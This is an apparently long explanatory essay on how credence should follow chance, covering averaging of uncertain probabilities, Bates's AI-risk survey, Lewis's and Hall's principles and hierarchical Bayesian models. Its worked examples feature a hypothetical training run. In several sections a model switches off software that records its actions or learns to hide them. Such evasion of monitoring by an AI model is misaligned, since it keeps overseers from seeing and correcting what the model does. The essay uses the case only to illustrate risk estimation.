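The dispute between averages has come up in forecasts of AI catastrophe. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund competition, Bates argued that "means are misleading" when someone multiplies several very uncertain probabilities. Bates used an adapted version of a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an AI catastrophe requires six steps, each with a probability conditional on the earlier ones. Forty-two people interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step. Each of 5,000 simulations picked one person's answer for each step at random and multiplied the six answers.

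About half of the simulations produced a risk below 3%, and around 5% produced a risk of 50% or more. Low results are common because the answers are multiplied together, so a single low answer keeps the product low whatever the others are. For example, four steps at 60%, one at 10% and a sixth that is certain give about 1.3%.

Bates reported a headline risk of 1.6%. To get it, Bates converted each simulated probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds (the nth root of the product of n numbers), and converted the result back into a probability. The ordinary mean of the same simulated probabilities was 9.65%. If the head of safety applied Bates's method to the three-hypothesis prior above, the result would be about two in a million.

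Bates defends moving away from the mean with examples. People have slightly fewer than two legs on average, but a shop that stocked trousers with 1.97 legs would not sell any. In another example, taken from the writer Scott Alexander, God tosses a coin and makes ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads, or none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

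In both examples, though, the average is of a count, and it misleads someone who mistakes it for the count they will actually find. The head of safety is instead averaging chances to get a credence in one event. The alien example also contains an average of this kind. The chance that civilisations exist is 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails, and the average, one half, is the credence someone should have before looking.

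Commenters on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, made the same point with Bates's figures. The simulations gave a 7.6% probability that the risk exceeds 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability of catastrophe, which is more than the headline figure of 1.6%.

Another commenter described a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean chance is 25%, so the bet is worth 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%, so someone who relied on it would turn down a good bet. The commenter still thought the geometric mean might be sensible for combining several people's forecasts, which is a different task from averaging over one person's credences about a chance.

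Bates replied that the distribution mattered more than the choice of average, and that reducing it to a single number loses information. If your house seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year, but the true chance is 50% if a bad electrician wired it and 1% otherwise, you should find out who did the wiring.

This is a good reason for the head of safety to keep her whole table, but not a reason to change the credence she calculates from it. Suppose a test could show whether θ is 1 in 10. If the test ruled that value out, her credence in catastrophe would fall about twelvefold, to roughly 1 in 11,000. If it confirmed the value, her credence would rise to 10%. She could not have learned from the median how much was at stake, since it is one in a million before the test and stays there in the 99% of cases where the test rules out 1 in 10.

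A distribution is useful in this way only if it separates possibilities she could investigate or act on, and Bates's may not. One commenter imagined two people who both give humanity a 50% chance of survival. The first thinks something like a coin toss in 2040 will settle it. The second thinks making AI safe is either easy or very hard, with a 99% chance of survival in one case and 1% in the other. The survey would record the same answer from both, so the spread of its results measures how much people's answers differ and may be little evidence of which kinds of world are possible.

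The simulations may also have added less than the headline suggests. Bates compared the 1.6% with 18.7%, the product of the typical answers at each step, and attributed the fall to uncertainty. But Bates calculated the typical answers using the geometric mean of the odds. The product of the ordinary means, which a commenter asked for, was 9.74%, almost the same as the ordinary mean of the simulations. This is expected, because for independent draws the average of the products equals the product of the averages.

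### Why credence should follow chance

Lewis did not try to prove the principle. He gave what he called undefended answers to his four questions and asked readers who disagreed to reconsider. But he showed that it implies many things people already believe about chance, including that chances obey the laws of probability and that the frequency of heads in a long series of tosses will very probably be close to the chance of heads. These results support the principle, but they would hardly persuade someone who doubts that chance should affect belief at all.

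The result about frequencies suggests a practical defence of the Principal Principle, but the defence is circular. Suppose Ann knows that her coin has a 0.9 chance of heads but has a credence of only 0.6 that it will land heads. She would accept 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. If she sold one on each of a thousand tosses, she would almost certainly lose about $200. But "almost certainly" only means that the chance of such a loss is very high. To conclude that she should expect the loss, she has to match her credence to that chance, which is the principle the defence was supposed to justify.

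Strevens (1999), in *Objective Probability as a Guide to the World*, argues that every attempt has a problem of this sort. He compares the task to justifying induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, which philosophers have struggled to defend without relying on induction itself. He concludes that no justification can be found.

Other philosophers have tried to start from accuracy. *Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle* (2013) describes two ways of doing so. One treats the true chance as the ideal credence, so that a credence is better the closer it is to the chance, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The other keeps the truth as the target and changes the rule for choosing between credences. The usual rule, dominance, rejects a credence if some other credence would be closer to the truth however things turned out. It can't decide between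 0.6 and 0.9 for heads, because 0.9 is closer if the coin lands heads and 0.6 is closer if it lands tails. A natural replacement uses the chances to calculate how inaccurate each credence can be expected to be. If the chance of heads is x, the expected squared error of a credence c is

x(1 − c)² + (1 − x)c² = (c − x)² + x(1 − x)

which is smallest when c equals x. Strevens's worry returns here, though, since a sceptic can ask why anyone should care about an expected error calculated from chances.

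Bradley instead starts from choice. If two actions have the same two possible outcomes, he argues, you should take the one that gives the better outcome a higher chance. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, every ticket has the same chance of winning, so you should be indifferent about which ticket a prize depends on. You must therefore have the same credence in each ticket winning, and since these credences add up to 1, each must be 0.01. If a coin has a 0.375 chance of landing heads, you should prefer betting on heads to betting on any 37 tickets, and prefer betting on any 38 tickets to betting on heads. Your credence in heads must therefore lie between 0.37 and 0.38. A lottery with more tickets would narrow this range.

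Bradley's formal proof also needs some modest assumptions about rational preference. His starting point is easier to accept than Lewis's, because few people would knowingly choose the worse chance of getting what they want. His only justification for it is that a higher chance of something you want is simply better than a lower one, so the rest of his argument won't persuade anyone who rejects that.

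A different kind of explanation appeals to how people who believe in chance use the concept. Lewis thought that we understand chance best through our opinions about reasonable credence. On this view, someone who is certain that the chance of heads is 0.9 but has a credence of 0.2 in heads doesn't understand what chance is. This doesn't settle whether anything in the world fits the concept, which may depend on what chances are. Khawaja (2022), in *Rationalizing the Principal Principle for Non-Humean Chance*, tries to justify the principle for chances that are basic features of the world, such as propensities. Humeans, who treat chances as patterns in what happens, seem to have a shorter justification. If you know that 90 of 100 tosses landed heads, and nothing distinguishes one toss from another, a credence of 0.9 in heads on any particular toss seems right.

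Wolfgang Schwarz defended the principle along these lines in 2014, using a principle of indifference, which spreads credence evenly over possibilities when there is no reason to favour any. *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle* (2025) objects that there may be no neutral way to spread credence evenly over the infinite histories common in modern physics, and that choosing a way may already depend on the chances. The paper's approach relies partly on exchangeability, the condition in de Finetti's theorem. If your credences about an endless series of tosses are exchangeable, and you suppose that the frequency of heads will settle at 0.9, your credence in heads on each toss must be 0.9.

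The averaging formula uses both the principle and the standard Bayesian assumption that conditional degrees of belief are conditional probabilities. Wallmann and Williamson, in *The Principal Principle and subjective Bayesianism*, find a tension between the two, which is a problem even for people who accept the principle.

The head of safety could get the same 0.109% from de Finetti's theorem without the principle, but only if she read her table as credences about long-run frequencies and regarded the next run as interchangeable with the rest of the series.

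## Using evidence that bears on the outcome directly

Suppose the head of safety starts the fifty-first run knowing that θ, the chance of catastrophe just before the start, is 0.1%. She could not really know this, but assuming it keeps the first case simple. The figure is illustrative, like all the developer's numbers. Halfway through the run, an engineer finds that the model has been switching off some of the software that records its actions.

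She has learned how the run is turning out, so her credence in a catastrophe should rise. But she has no reason to change her mind about θ, because the chance at the start was 0.1% whatever happened later.

Lewis's rule doesn't cover this case. It sets her credence equal to a chance only if the rest of her evidence is admissible, and the warning sign is inadmissible relative to the chance at the start. If she applied the rule anyway, her credence would have to stay at 0.1% even after she saw the warning sign. She needs a different conditional-credence rule, meaning a rule that sets credence in an outcome, supposing a stated chance and stated evidence.

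### Hall's rule and two kinds of expert

The philosopher Ned Hall proposed using the chance of the outcome conditional on the evidence. As Wallmann and Williamson state it, the rule looks just like Lewis's:

C(A | X and E) = x

The difference is that X is now the proposition that the chance of A *conditional on E* is x. If A is a catastrophe and E is the warning sign, the head of safety should ask what the chance of a catastrophe was at the start, conditional on the run showing the sign. She no longer has to decide whether E is admissible. If E doesn't change the chance of A, Hall's rule gives the same answer as Lewis's.

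The rule also follows from a simpler principle, which *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* begins with. If you suppose that a complete set of chances is the true one, your credence in every proposition should match its chance in that set. This applies to your credence that the sign occurs and to your credence that the sign and a catastrophe both occur. Dividing the second credence by the first gives your credence in a catastrophe given the sign, so that must match the conditional chance too.

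Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, compares chance to an expert and distinguishes two reasons for deferring to an expert. We defer to a database expert because they have more information than we do, and to an analyst expert because they are better at judging how strongly one thing is evidence for another.

If the night-shift engineer has read the logs and the head of safety has not, she can adopt his credence as it stands, provided she knows nothing relevant that he doesn't. Suppose she then calls a retired statistician who has studied monitoring failures for years but hasn't heard about tonight's sign. She should ask what the statistician's credence in a catastrophe would be if the sign had appeared, and adopt that rather than the statistician's present credence.

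Hall's rule treats chance as it would the statistician. The chances at the start of the run do not reflect anything that happened afterwards, but they include a chance for each combination of sign and outcome, so they determine how much the sign should count. *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* gives chance both roles by identifying the chances at a given time with the credences of a perfect reasoner who has all the facts that anyone could find out by then. By the middle of the run, a reasoner who has only the facts available at the start is missing information but can still analyse evidence perfectly.

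### A warning sign halfway through

To use Hall's rule, the head of safety needs to know how often the sign appears. Suppose it appears in 50% of the runs that end in catastrophe and in 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 runs with a starting chance of 0.1%, we would expect 100 to end in catastrophe, and 50 of those to show the sign. Of the 99,900 harmless runs, 999 would show it as well. So 1,049 runs show the sign and 50 of them end in catastrophe. As a formula:

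chance of A given E = (0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.048

Her credence should therefore rise from 0.1% to about 4.8%. A catastrophe is still unlikely, because false alarms outnumber true ones by about twenty to one, but a board that accepted a 0.1% risk might well stop the run at 4.8%. If the run reached the halfway point without the sign, her credence should fall to about 0.05%.

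Her credence after seeing the sign depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the sign appeared in only 0.1% of harmless runs, her credence would be about 33%, and if it appeared in 5% of them, about 1%. If every catastrophic run showed the sign, instead of half of them, her credence would only rise from 4.8% to 9.1%. Ordinary runs provide some evidence about false alarms, but nobody has observed a catastrophic run, so the 50% figure for catastrophic runs has to come from deliberate tests or from a theory of how such a run would unfold.

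She could also use the chance at the midpoint instead of the start. By then the sign is part of the run's history, so it is admissible and Lewis's original rule applies again. On his account, each later chance is the earlier one conditional on what happened in between. If the sign is the only relevant thing that has happened, the midpoint chance is 4.8%, and so is her credence.

The midpoint chance may depend on things she cannot see. In the earlier example, there was a 1% chance that by this stage the model would have learned to hide some of its actions, which would put the chance of catastrophe at 8% instead of 0.02%. Suppose the sign appears in 62% of runs where the model has learned to hide and in 0.43% of runs where it has not. (These rates produce the 50% and 1% used above, allowing for rounding.) Her credence that the model is hiding something should then rise from 1% to about 59.3%,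 and her expected chance is

0.593 × 0.08 + 0.407 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.048

She gets 4.8% again, although the actual chance is now either 8% or 0.02%.

She must not count the sign twice. If an analyst has read the logs and puts the midpoint chance at 4.8%, that figure already takes the sign into account. Multiplying the odds by fifty, because the sign is fifty times as common in catastrophic runs, would wrongly raise the figure to 71%. The opposite mistake is to treat a forecast made before the sign appeared as current. Anyone who supplies a mid-run figure should therefore say what evidence went into it.

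### When the starting chance is unknown

The sign is also evidence about θ, because it appears more often in dangerous processes than in safe ones. This example uses the head of safety's earlier prior over three possible chances and assumes that the sign's rates in dangerous and safe processes are the same under each.

| Possible θ | Credence before the sign | Credence after the sign | Chance of catastrophe given the sign | Contribution |
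|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 85.4% | 0.005% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 9.0% | 4.8% | 0.43% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 5.6% | 85% | 4.7% |
| **All** | **100%** | **100%** | | **about 5.2%** |

Both middle columns have changed. If she updated the chances but left her credences in the three hypotheses at 90%, 9% and 1%, she would report about 1.3%, a quarter of the right answer. The sign is equally common among catastrophic runs under every θ, and likewise among harmless runs, so it gives her no further evidence about θ once she knows how the run ended. If the run ends harmlessly, her credence in the worst hypothesis drops from 5.6% to about 0.9%, the same as if the sign had never appeared. After a harmless run, the sign would still be evidence that the process is dangerous only if harmless runs of a dangerous process showed it more often than harmless runs of a safe one.

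### Initial credences and past chances

Lewis's rule and Hall's both apply to initial credences, the ones someone could reasonably have before getting any evidence. It is easy to apply them to current credences by mistake, and *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle* (Meacham 2010) shows that this leads to a contradiction. Suppose the head of safety has watched a run end in catastrophe, and is certain both that it did and that θ was 0.001. If her *current* credence in the catastrophe, given that θ was 0.001, had to be 0.001, she would have to be both certain that the catastrophe happened and almost certain that it didn't. Lewis applied his rule to current credences in a later paper. She can avoid the contradiction by applying the rule to her initial credences and then conditionalizing on everything she has learned since, including the outcome.

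The other mistake Meacham discusses is tying the rule to the time when someone holds the credence. If you know that a coin tossed in 1900 had a one-half chance of heads, and nothing else relevant, your credence that it landed heads should be one half, even though you weren't alive in 1900. Likewise, a head of safety who joins the company after a run has finished can start from the chance of catastrophe at launch and adjust for what she has found out since.

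Meacham also disputes the common view among philosophers that Lewis needed to restrict the evidence to deal with crystal balls that show the future. If an infallible ball has already shown a catastrophe, then the history up to now, which includes that prediction, guarantees a catastrophe. Its chance is therefore already 1, and there is no conflict between the chance and what the ball shows. If someone merely believes that the ball is infallible while knowing that the chance is one half, her certainty is unreasonable.

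According to Meacham, the restriction makes Lewis's first rule strong enough. Suppose two set-ups would each give a θ of 0.001, and the head of safety thinks them equally likely. If the rule covered only the supposition that θ is 0.001, she could have a credence in catastrophe of 0.002 given one set-up and 0 given the other, because they average 0.001. Treating the details of the set-up as admissible rules this out. Meacham prefers Lewis's second formulation, which starts from a complete history up to a time and a complete theory of chance, and so needs no separate test of admissibility.

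Sometimes no history up to a single time matches the evidence. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* (Meacham 2005) gives an example from statistical mechanics, in which we know a system's temperature at an early and a late time and want the chance that it had a certain temperature in between. Engineers would face a similar problem if the logs had a gap with normal readings on either side. To handle such cases, Meacham lets chances depend on conditions other than complete histories.

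We then have to state the conditions each chance is relative to. Suppose a run uses seed 1, 2 or 3, each with an equal chance. The chance of seed 1 is one third relative to all three options, but one half relative to "1 or 2" or to "1 or 3". Whichever seed is in use, at least one of those narrower descriptions is true. So if the rule told us to match credence to the chance relative to any true description, someone who knew only that the seed was 1, 2 or 3 would need a credence in seed 1 of both one third and one half. Meacham avoids this by matching credence to the chance relative to all of one's evidence.

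### Theories of chance that undermine themselves

Humeans have a further difficulty with Lewis's rule, because they think that chances depend on the overall pattern of events, including future ones. Take a very crude Humean view, on which θ is simply the proportion of all training runs, past and future, that end in catastrophe. Suppose there will only ever be 1,000 runs and exactly one of them will be catastrophic, which makes θ 0.001. If the runs are independent, the chance of having no catastrophes at all is

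0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

But if there were no catastrophes, the proportion would be zero, and so would θ. The theory that θ is 0.001 therefore gives a 37% chance to a future in which it would be false, which philosophers call undermining.

Given the theory, Lewis's rule requires a credence of 0.37 in a future without catastrophes, but logic requires a credence of zero, because the theory implies that there will be a catastrophe. *Raid! Dissolving the Big, Bad Bug* (Ismael 2008) explains why Lewis found this contradiction hard to escape. On a Humean view, a theory of chance contains information about the future, which suggests that it is inadmissible. But if the theory is inadmissible, Lewis could hardly ever use his rule.

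In 1994 Lewis accepted a repair that came mainly from Michael Thau and from Hall (1994), in *Correcting the guide to objective chance*. It is known as the New Principle:

C(A | H and T) = ch(A | T)

Here H is the history so far, T is the theory of chance, and ch gives the present chances according to T. This is in effect Hall's rule with the theory treated as evidence. In the example, T implies exactly one catastrophe, so the chance of no catastrophe given T is zero, as it should be.

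Lewis was not entirely happy with this. He still thought the original rule captured what people mean by chance, so nothing in a Humean world would quite count as chance. Vranas (2004), in *Have Your Cake and Eat It Too*, argues that Lewis could have kept the original rule even if he had to give up his reformulation of it. Hall denies that having to change the rule is a serious problem for Humeans.

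Ismael would make the rule simpler instead. She thinks that Lewis went wrong by conditionalizing on the theory of chance. Someone who uses a theory to make predictions doesn't have to include its truth among her evidence, just as someone who draws a logical inference doesn't need an extra premise saying that the inference is valid. In her version, credence given the history should equal the chance, and anyone unsure which theory is right should average:

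C(A) = C(T₁) × ch₁(A) + C(T₂) × ch₂(A) + …

where ch₁ gives the chances according to theory T₁, and so on. A Humean who doesn't know the future can't be certain of any theory of chance, so she never has to combine full belief in a theory with some credence in a future that refutes it.

Ismael's recipe still gives inconsistent credences if the number of runs is fixed. Suppose the head of safety divides her credence equally between θ = 0 and θ = 0.001 in the 1,000-run example. Averaging gives her a credence of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.37 ≈ 0.68 in no catastrophes. But on the crude Humean view, "no catastrophes" and "θ is 0" are the same state of affairs, and she gave that 0.5. Ismael replies that theories of chance normally cover only finite stretches of events that more events could follow, so they give no chance to the complete record. This reply suits training runs, since nobody knows how many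 there will be, but it doesn't help when the number is fixed.

For a single run, this makes very little difference. Before any of the 1,000 runs, the chance that a particular run is catastrophic, given that exactly one is, equals θ, or 1 in 1,000. After fifty clean runs, the New Principle gives 1 in 950 for each remaining run, or about 0.105% instead of 0.1%. With a million runs and a thousand catastrophes, it would give 0.100005% after the same fifty clean runs. The head of safety's candidates for θ differ by a factor of 100,000, so she can ignore undermining unless she is assigning a credence to the entire future record.

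### Combining a chance with weaker evidence

Wallmann and Williamson argue that Lewis's principle conflicts with subjective Bayesianism, which lets people choose their initial credences fairly freely and treats conditional degrees of belief as conditional probabilities. In their example, you know that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. You also have a credence of 0.3 that Fred's cancer will return, perhaps based on a competent doctor's opinion, but you don't know the chance that it will. You then suppose that either both events happen or neither does.

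If you treat the two events as independent beforehand, your credence that both will happen is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and your credence that neither will is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The supposition rules out every other case, so your credence in rain must now be one half. Wallmann and Williamson find this unreasonable. They argue that a known chance is better evidence than a doctor's opinion, so you should at least be allowed to keep your credence closer to 0.7 than to 0.3.

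A subjective Bayesian could say that a credence of 0.3 in the cancer's return was unreasonable to begin with, but the view is subjective largely because it permits such credences. Another reply is that, under Hall's rule, your credence should match the chance of rain *given that rain and the cancer go together*, and you know only the chance of rain. Wallmann and Williamson answer that it would be bizarre to ignore the known chance of 0.7, especially if no fact about the past or present could change it.

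But the calculation does not ignore the chance. If the chance of rain were 0.9 instead of 0.7, your credence in rain would come out at about 79% instead of 50%. With chance x and weaker credence y, the general result is

xy / (xy + (1 − x)(1 − y))

Suppose the head of safety is certain that θ is 0.001 and has a credence of 0.3 in some other event. She then learns that the run will end in catastrophe if and only if that event happens. Her credence in catastrophe falls to about 0.0004, which is lower than both 0.001 and 0.3. That seems right, because either both events happen or neither does, and each was unlikely.

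*Admissibility Troubles for Bayesian Direct Inference Principles* (Wallmann and Hawthorne, 2018) gives a related case that shows why it matters exactly what someone has learned. John tells Maria at a dice table that he will buy her dinner if, and only if, the next throw comes up seven. The chance of a seven is 1 in 6. Suppose Maria already thought it 80% likely that John would buy dinner, whatever the dice did. If she adds only "dinner if and only if seven" to her evidence, her credence in a seven rises to about 44%. Wallmann thinks such statements should not move her credence away from the chance, and that the Bayesian account therefore fails, while Hawthorne thinks they should move it and that the account is correct.

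Maria's case seems much less odd if we describe her evidence more fully. She has learned that John made a promise, and he was no more likely to make it if a seven was coming. So her credence in a seven should stay at 1 in 6, and her credence in dinner should fall to match it. Similarly, an insurance policy that pays out only after a catastrophe gives the head of safety no new evidence about the run, no matter how unlikely she had thought a payout was.

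This does not answer Wallmann and Williamson completely, since their example involves only a supposition, not a promise. Their own solution is a form of objective Bayesianism, which works out new credences for each body of evidence instead of deriving them all from one initial set. It allows a credence of 0.7 in rain, but only by treating the link between rain and cancer as admissible. The warning sign cannot be admissible in that way, because then her credence would stay at 0.1%. The dispute does not affect her 4.8%, because every figure in the calculation was a chance.

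| Evidence | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from before the run | Earlier logs, the code, the state of the barriers | Use Lewis's rule, and let the evidence change the credence in each possible θ |
| A sign during the run, with θ known | The model switches off recording software | Use Hall's rule: follow the starting chance conditional on the sign |
| A sign during the run, with θ unknown | The same sign, with three possible values of θ | Update the credence in each θ, then average the chances conditional on the sign |
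| A midpoint chance that already reflects the sign | An estimate by someone who has read the logs | Use Lewis's rule at the midpoint, and do not count the sign again |
| The outcome itself | A confirmed catastrophe | Conditionalize on it, whatever θ was |
| A complete Humean theory of chance | "Exactly one run in 1,000 will be catastrophic" | Use the New Principle, which barely changes the figure for one run |
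| A bare link to a less certain claim | "Catastrophe if and only if this other event happens" | Conditionalize as usual, though Wallmann and Williamson disagree |

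## Building a hierarchical model of the chance

The head of safety picked her three possible values of θ by hand: one in a million, one in 1,000 and one in ten. Using only three values kept the arithmetic short, but θ could take any value in between. Her table also leaves out how the chance on one run relates to the chance on another. She has to specify that relation before she can use fifty earlier runs as evidence about the fifty-first.

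A hierarchical model does this in layers. Outcomes depend on a chance, and the chance comes from a distribution whose own parameters are uncertain.

### Outcomes, chances and families

Call a group of runs with similar scale, methods and precautions a family. For run i in the family, let yᵢ be 1 if the run ends in catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't. Reading "~" as "comes from", the model is

yᵢ ~ Bernoulli(θᵢ)

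θᵢ ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ)

μ, κ ~ the head of safety's prior for the family

The Bernoulli distribution describes a single yes-or-no outcome, which here is a catastrophe with chance θᵢ. The beta distribution describes how θ varies across the family. Its height at each θ between 0 and 1 is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, where a = μκ and b = (1 − μ)κ. The family mean, μ (mu), is the average chance. A larger concentration, κ (kappa), means the individual chances cluster more closely around that average, because the variance of θ is μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1).

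Suppose μ is 0.1%. If κ is 10,000, about 95% of the family's runs have a θ between 0.05% and 0.17%. If κ is 10, about 90% of the runs have a θ below one in a million, while about 2% have a θ above 1%. The average θ is the same in both cases, but when κ is 10, almost all the danger comes from the few runs with a high θ.

Textbooks usually write the beta distribution with a and b, but using a mean and a measure of spread instead can make the model easier to fit. Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, fitted a similar model to records of nuclear plants losing their outside power supply. With the equivalents of a and b, two runs of their simulation still gave different results after more than a million steps, because the two parameters rose and fell together. When they switched to the mean and a measure of relative spread, the simulation converged within a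 few thousand steps.

The bottom layer, which statisticians call the hyperprior, holds the head of safety's uncertainty about the family itself. She might have a credence of 0.9 that μ is 0.0001 and 0.1 that it is 0.01. Her expected chance for the next run is then

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

or 0.109%, which happens to match her earlier table.

κ does not appear in this calculation. If every run draws its own θ and happens only once, κ has no effect on any pattern of outcomes, since someone who knew μ would treat the runs as independent events with chance μ. The developer therefore can't learn κ from a list of single runs, however long. It would need several outcomes from the same θ, for example by repeating one recipe with fresh seeds, and nobody would do that with a dangerous recipe just to measure κ.

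### Priors for someone who knows very little

Now suppose all the runs in a family share one θ, and the head of safety wants a prior for it that assumes as little as possible. She has several candidates.

| Prior for θ | How it spreads credence | Credence that θ is below 1% | Expected chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Equally over ranges of equal width | 1% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | More heavily near 0 and 1 | 6% | 50% |
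| Log-uniform, from one in a million to one | Equally over each factor of ten | 67% | 7.2% |
| 90% on zero, the rest log-uniform | As above, after setting aside a lump at zero | 97% | 0.72% |

The uniform prior is the beta distribution with a = b = 1, or μ = 0.5 and κ = 2. It is less neutral than it looks. Someone who adopts it is 99% sure that the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 100, and must assign a credence of 50% to catastrophe on the first run in the family.

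The Jeffreys prior has a = b = ½. The statistician Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule that would give consistent answers when the same unknown was described on different scales, such as the chance or the odds. The prior is symmetric about one half, so its mean is also 50%.

With a log-uniform prior, θ is as likely to lie between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between one in ten and one. That suits someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude. The mean is (1 − 10⁻⁶)/ln(10⁶), or about 7.2%, although the median is only 1 in 1,000. The mean depends a good deal on the end points. It falls to 4.8% if she extends the range down to one in a billion, and to 0.87% if she keeps the original lower limit and caps θ at one in ten. She has to choose a lower limit above zero, because a range that reached zero would contain infinitely many tenfold intervals, and they can't all have the same positive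 credence.

None of these three priors gives any credence to θ being exactly zero. The lump of credence at zero covers the possibility that a run can't produce the catastrophe, perhaps because the model is far too weak to cause a thousand deaths. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) conflicts with this, because it holds that safeguards can make a risk as small as we like but never zero. That rule seems right for a nuclear plant, where the hazard is certainly present and only the barriers are in doubt, but in a training run the hazard may be absent. The size of the lump needs a proper argument, because raising it from 90% to 99% cuts the expected chance tenfold.

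Knowing nothing about θ doesn't determine which of these priors to use, because the result of spreading credence evenly depends on the unit. If the head of safety spreads her credence evenly over the chance of catastrophe on one run, her expected chance for a run is 50%. But she knows just as little about the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten runs, and if she spreads her credence evenly over that instead, her expected chance for one run is 1/11, or about 9%. If she divides the run into ten stages with the same chance of catastrophe and spreads her credence evenly over the chance for a stage, she gets 10/11 for the run, or about 91%. The Jeffreys rule avoids this dependence on scale, but it gives different priors to someone who will record each run separately and someone who will only record whether a batch of ten went wrong.

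So she has to defend a prior using what she does know, such as how capable the model is and what her engineers think a catastrophe would require. If she can defend several priors this way, she may have to report more than one answer.

### Why the average is enough for a single bet

A hierarchical model may seem unnecessary if only one run is in question. Using her three-hypothesis table, the head of safety should value a ticket that pays $1,000 if the next run ends in catastrophe at $1.09, and so should a colleague who is certain that θ is 0.109%. The statistician Leonard Savage made this objection to attaching probabilities to probabilities in the 1950s. He argued that anyone who does so can work out the average and use it as an ordinary probability for the bet, so the extra layer achieves nothing. He also saw no natural place to stop, since someone who needs a second probability because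 she is unsure of the first might need a third because she is unsure of the second.

Lewis accepts the averaging, since his own coin example averages three chances to get 62%. But his account removes the regress. He calls credence about chance a "hybrid" and avoids the phrase "second-order probabilities" because it suggests one kind of probability applied to itself. When the head of safety has a credence of 0.01 that θ is one in ten, she is unsure of a fact about the training process, just as she might be unsure how many chips it uses. She isn't doubting her own credences. μ and κ are further such facts, about how chances vary across a family. She can stop adding layers when she has no more such facts to be unsure about.

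Kaplan and Garrick faced the same puzzle in their work. Whenever they presented a risk estimate, somebody asked how confident they were in it. The estimate already expressed their confidence, so the question seemed to be how confident they were in their confidence, which they thought had no answer. They found a sensible question behind it by comparing two questions about a coin. The first is how probable heads is on the next toss, which a single number answers. The second is what share of the next 10,000 tosses will land heads, and its answer is a curve that gives a probability for each possible share. The mean of this curve is the probability of heads on the next toss, but the mean alone is not enough to recover the curve.

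### Where the spread matters

Over many runs the mean is no longer enough, as the earlier case of divided belief showed, and with the three-hypothesis table the gap is wider still. Suppose the head of safety expects 100 runs with the same set-up, so that all of them share one θ. For each hypothesis in her table, she can calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe, 1 − (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰, and then average:

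0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.095 + 0.01 × 0.99997 ≈ 0.019

Her credence in at least one catastrophe is about 1.9%. If she had thrown away the table and treated the mean of 0.109% as a known chance, she would have got

1 − (1 − 0.00109)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.103

or 10.3%, more than five times as much.

If the developer carries on regardless, the expected number of catastrophes in 100 runs is 0.109, whether the runs share an unknown chance or each has a known chance of 0.109%. With a shared unknown chance, the catastrophes come in clusters. Usually the process is safe and nothing happens in 100 runs, but if θ is one in ten, the developer can expect ten catastrophes. Given at least one catastrophe, the expected total is nearly six, compared with barely more than one when the chance is known. A real developer would presumably stop after the first catastrophe and avoid the later ones in the cluster, so its board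 should look at the 1.9% chance of at least one catastrophe.

Her credence in at least one catastrophe over the 100 runs depends on how much the runs share. If the developer rebuilds its set-up after every ten runs, and each rebuild amounts to a fresh draw from the table, her credence rises to about 7.2%. If every run were a fresh draw, it would be 10.3% again. Varying the set-up reduces the number of catastrophes that one flaw can cause, but it also makes it more likely that at least one set-up is dangerous.

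Spread also governs learning. If the next run ended in catastrophe, her expected chance for the run after it, with the same θ, would be

mean + variance/mean

which for her table is about 9.2%. Someone certain that θ was 0.109% would have no variance, and would go on saying 0.109% after the disaster. The beta distribution works in the same way. With μ = 0.001, one catastrophe raises the expected chance to (μκ + 1)/(κ + 1), which is 9.2% if κ is 10 and only 0.11% if κ is 10,000. Clean runs, too, lower a spread-out prior faster than a concentrated one.

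### How nuclear engineers use the method

Kaplan and Garrick called their framework "probability of frequency", and risk analysts have used versions of it ever since. They begin by asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and an amount of damage. From this list, an analyst can draw a curve showing how often damage of at least a given size occurs. Since nobody knows those frequencies exactly, the analyst draws a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. At 1,000 deaths, for example, the 90% curve shows the frequency that the analyst is 90% confident accidents at least that bad do not exceed.

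They explain the updating with an unplanned turbine shutdown. Engineers at one plant have general knowledge of turbines, the plant's own record, and the records of similar plants. In the two-stage version, the engineers use the general knowledge and the other plants' records to estimate how the shutdown rate varies from plant to plant, then update that distribution on their own plant's record. A developer could do much the same, with other families of runs in place of other plants.

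The method proved especially useful for events that had hardly ever happened. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, estimated how often reactor cores melt. They formed a distribution from the operating record, including near misses, and then updated it on the estimate in the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 assessment of nuclear accidents. In a 1990 article, George Apostolakis argued more generally that Bayesian probability is the right framework for combining expert opinion with observations when events are rare. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite that article as a precedent for their own work on AI. They split a scenario such as a cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step succeeds, and the damage. Experts give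 a most likely value and a range for each part, and a computer draws values at random thousands of times to produce a distribution for the total damage.

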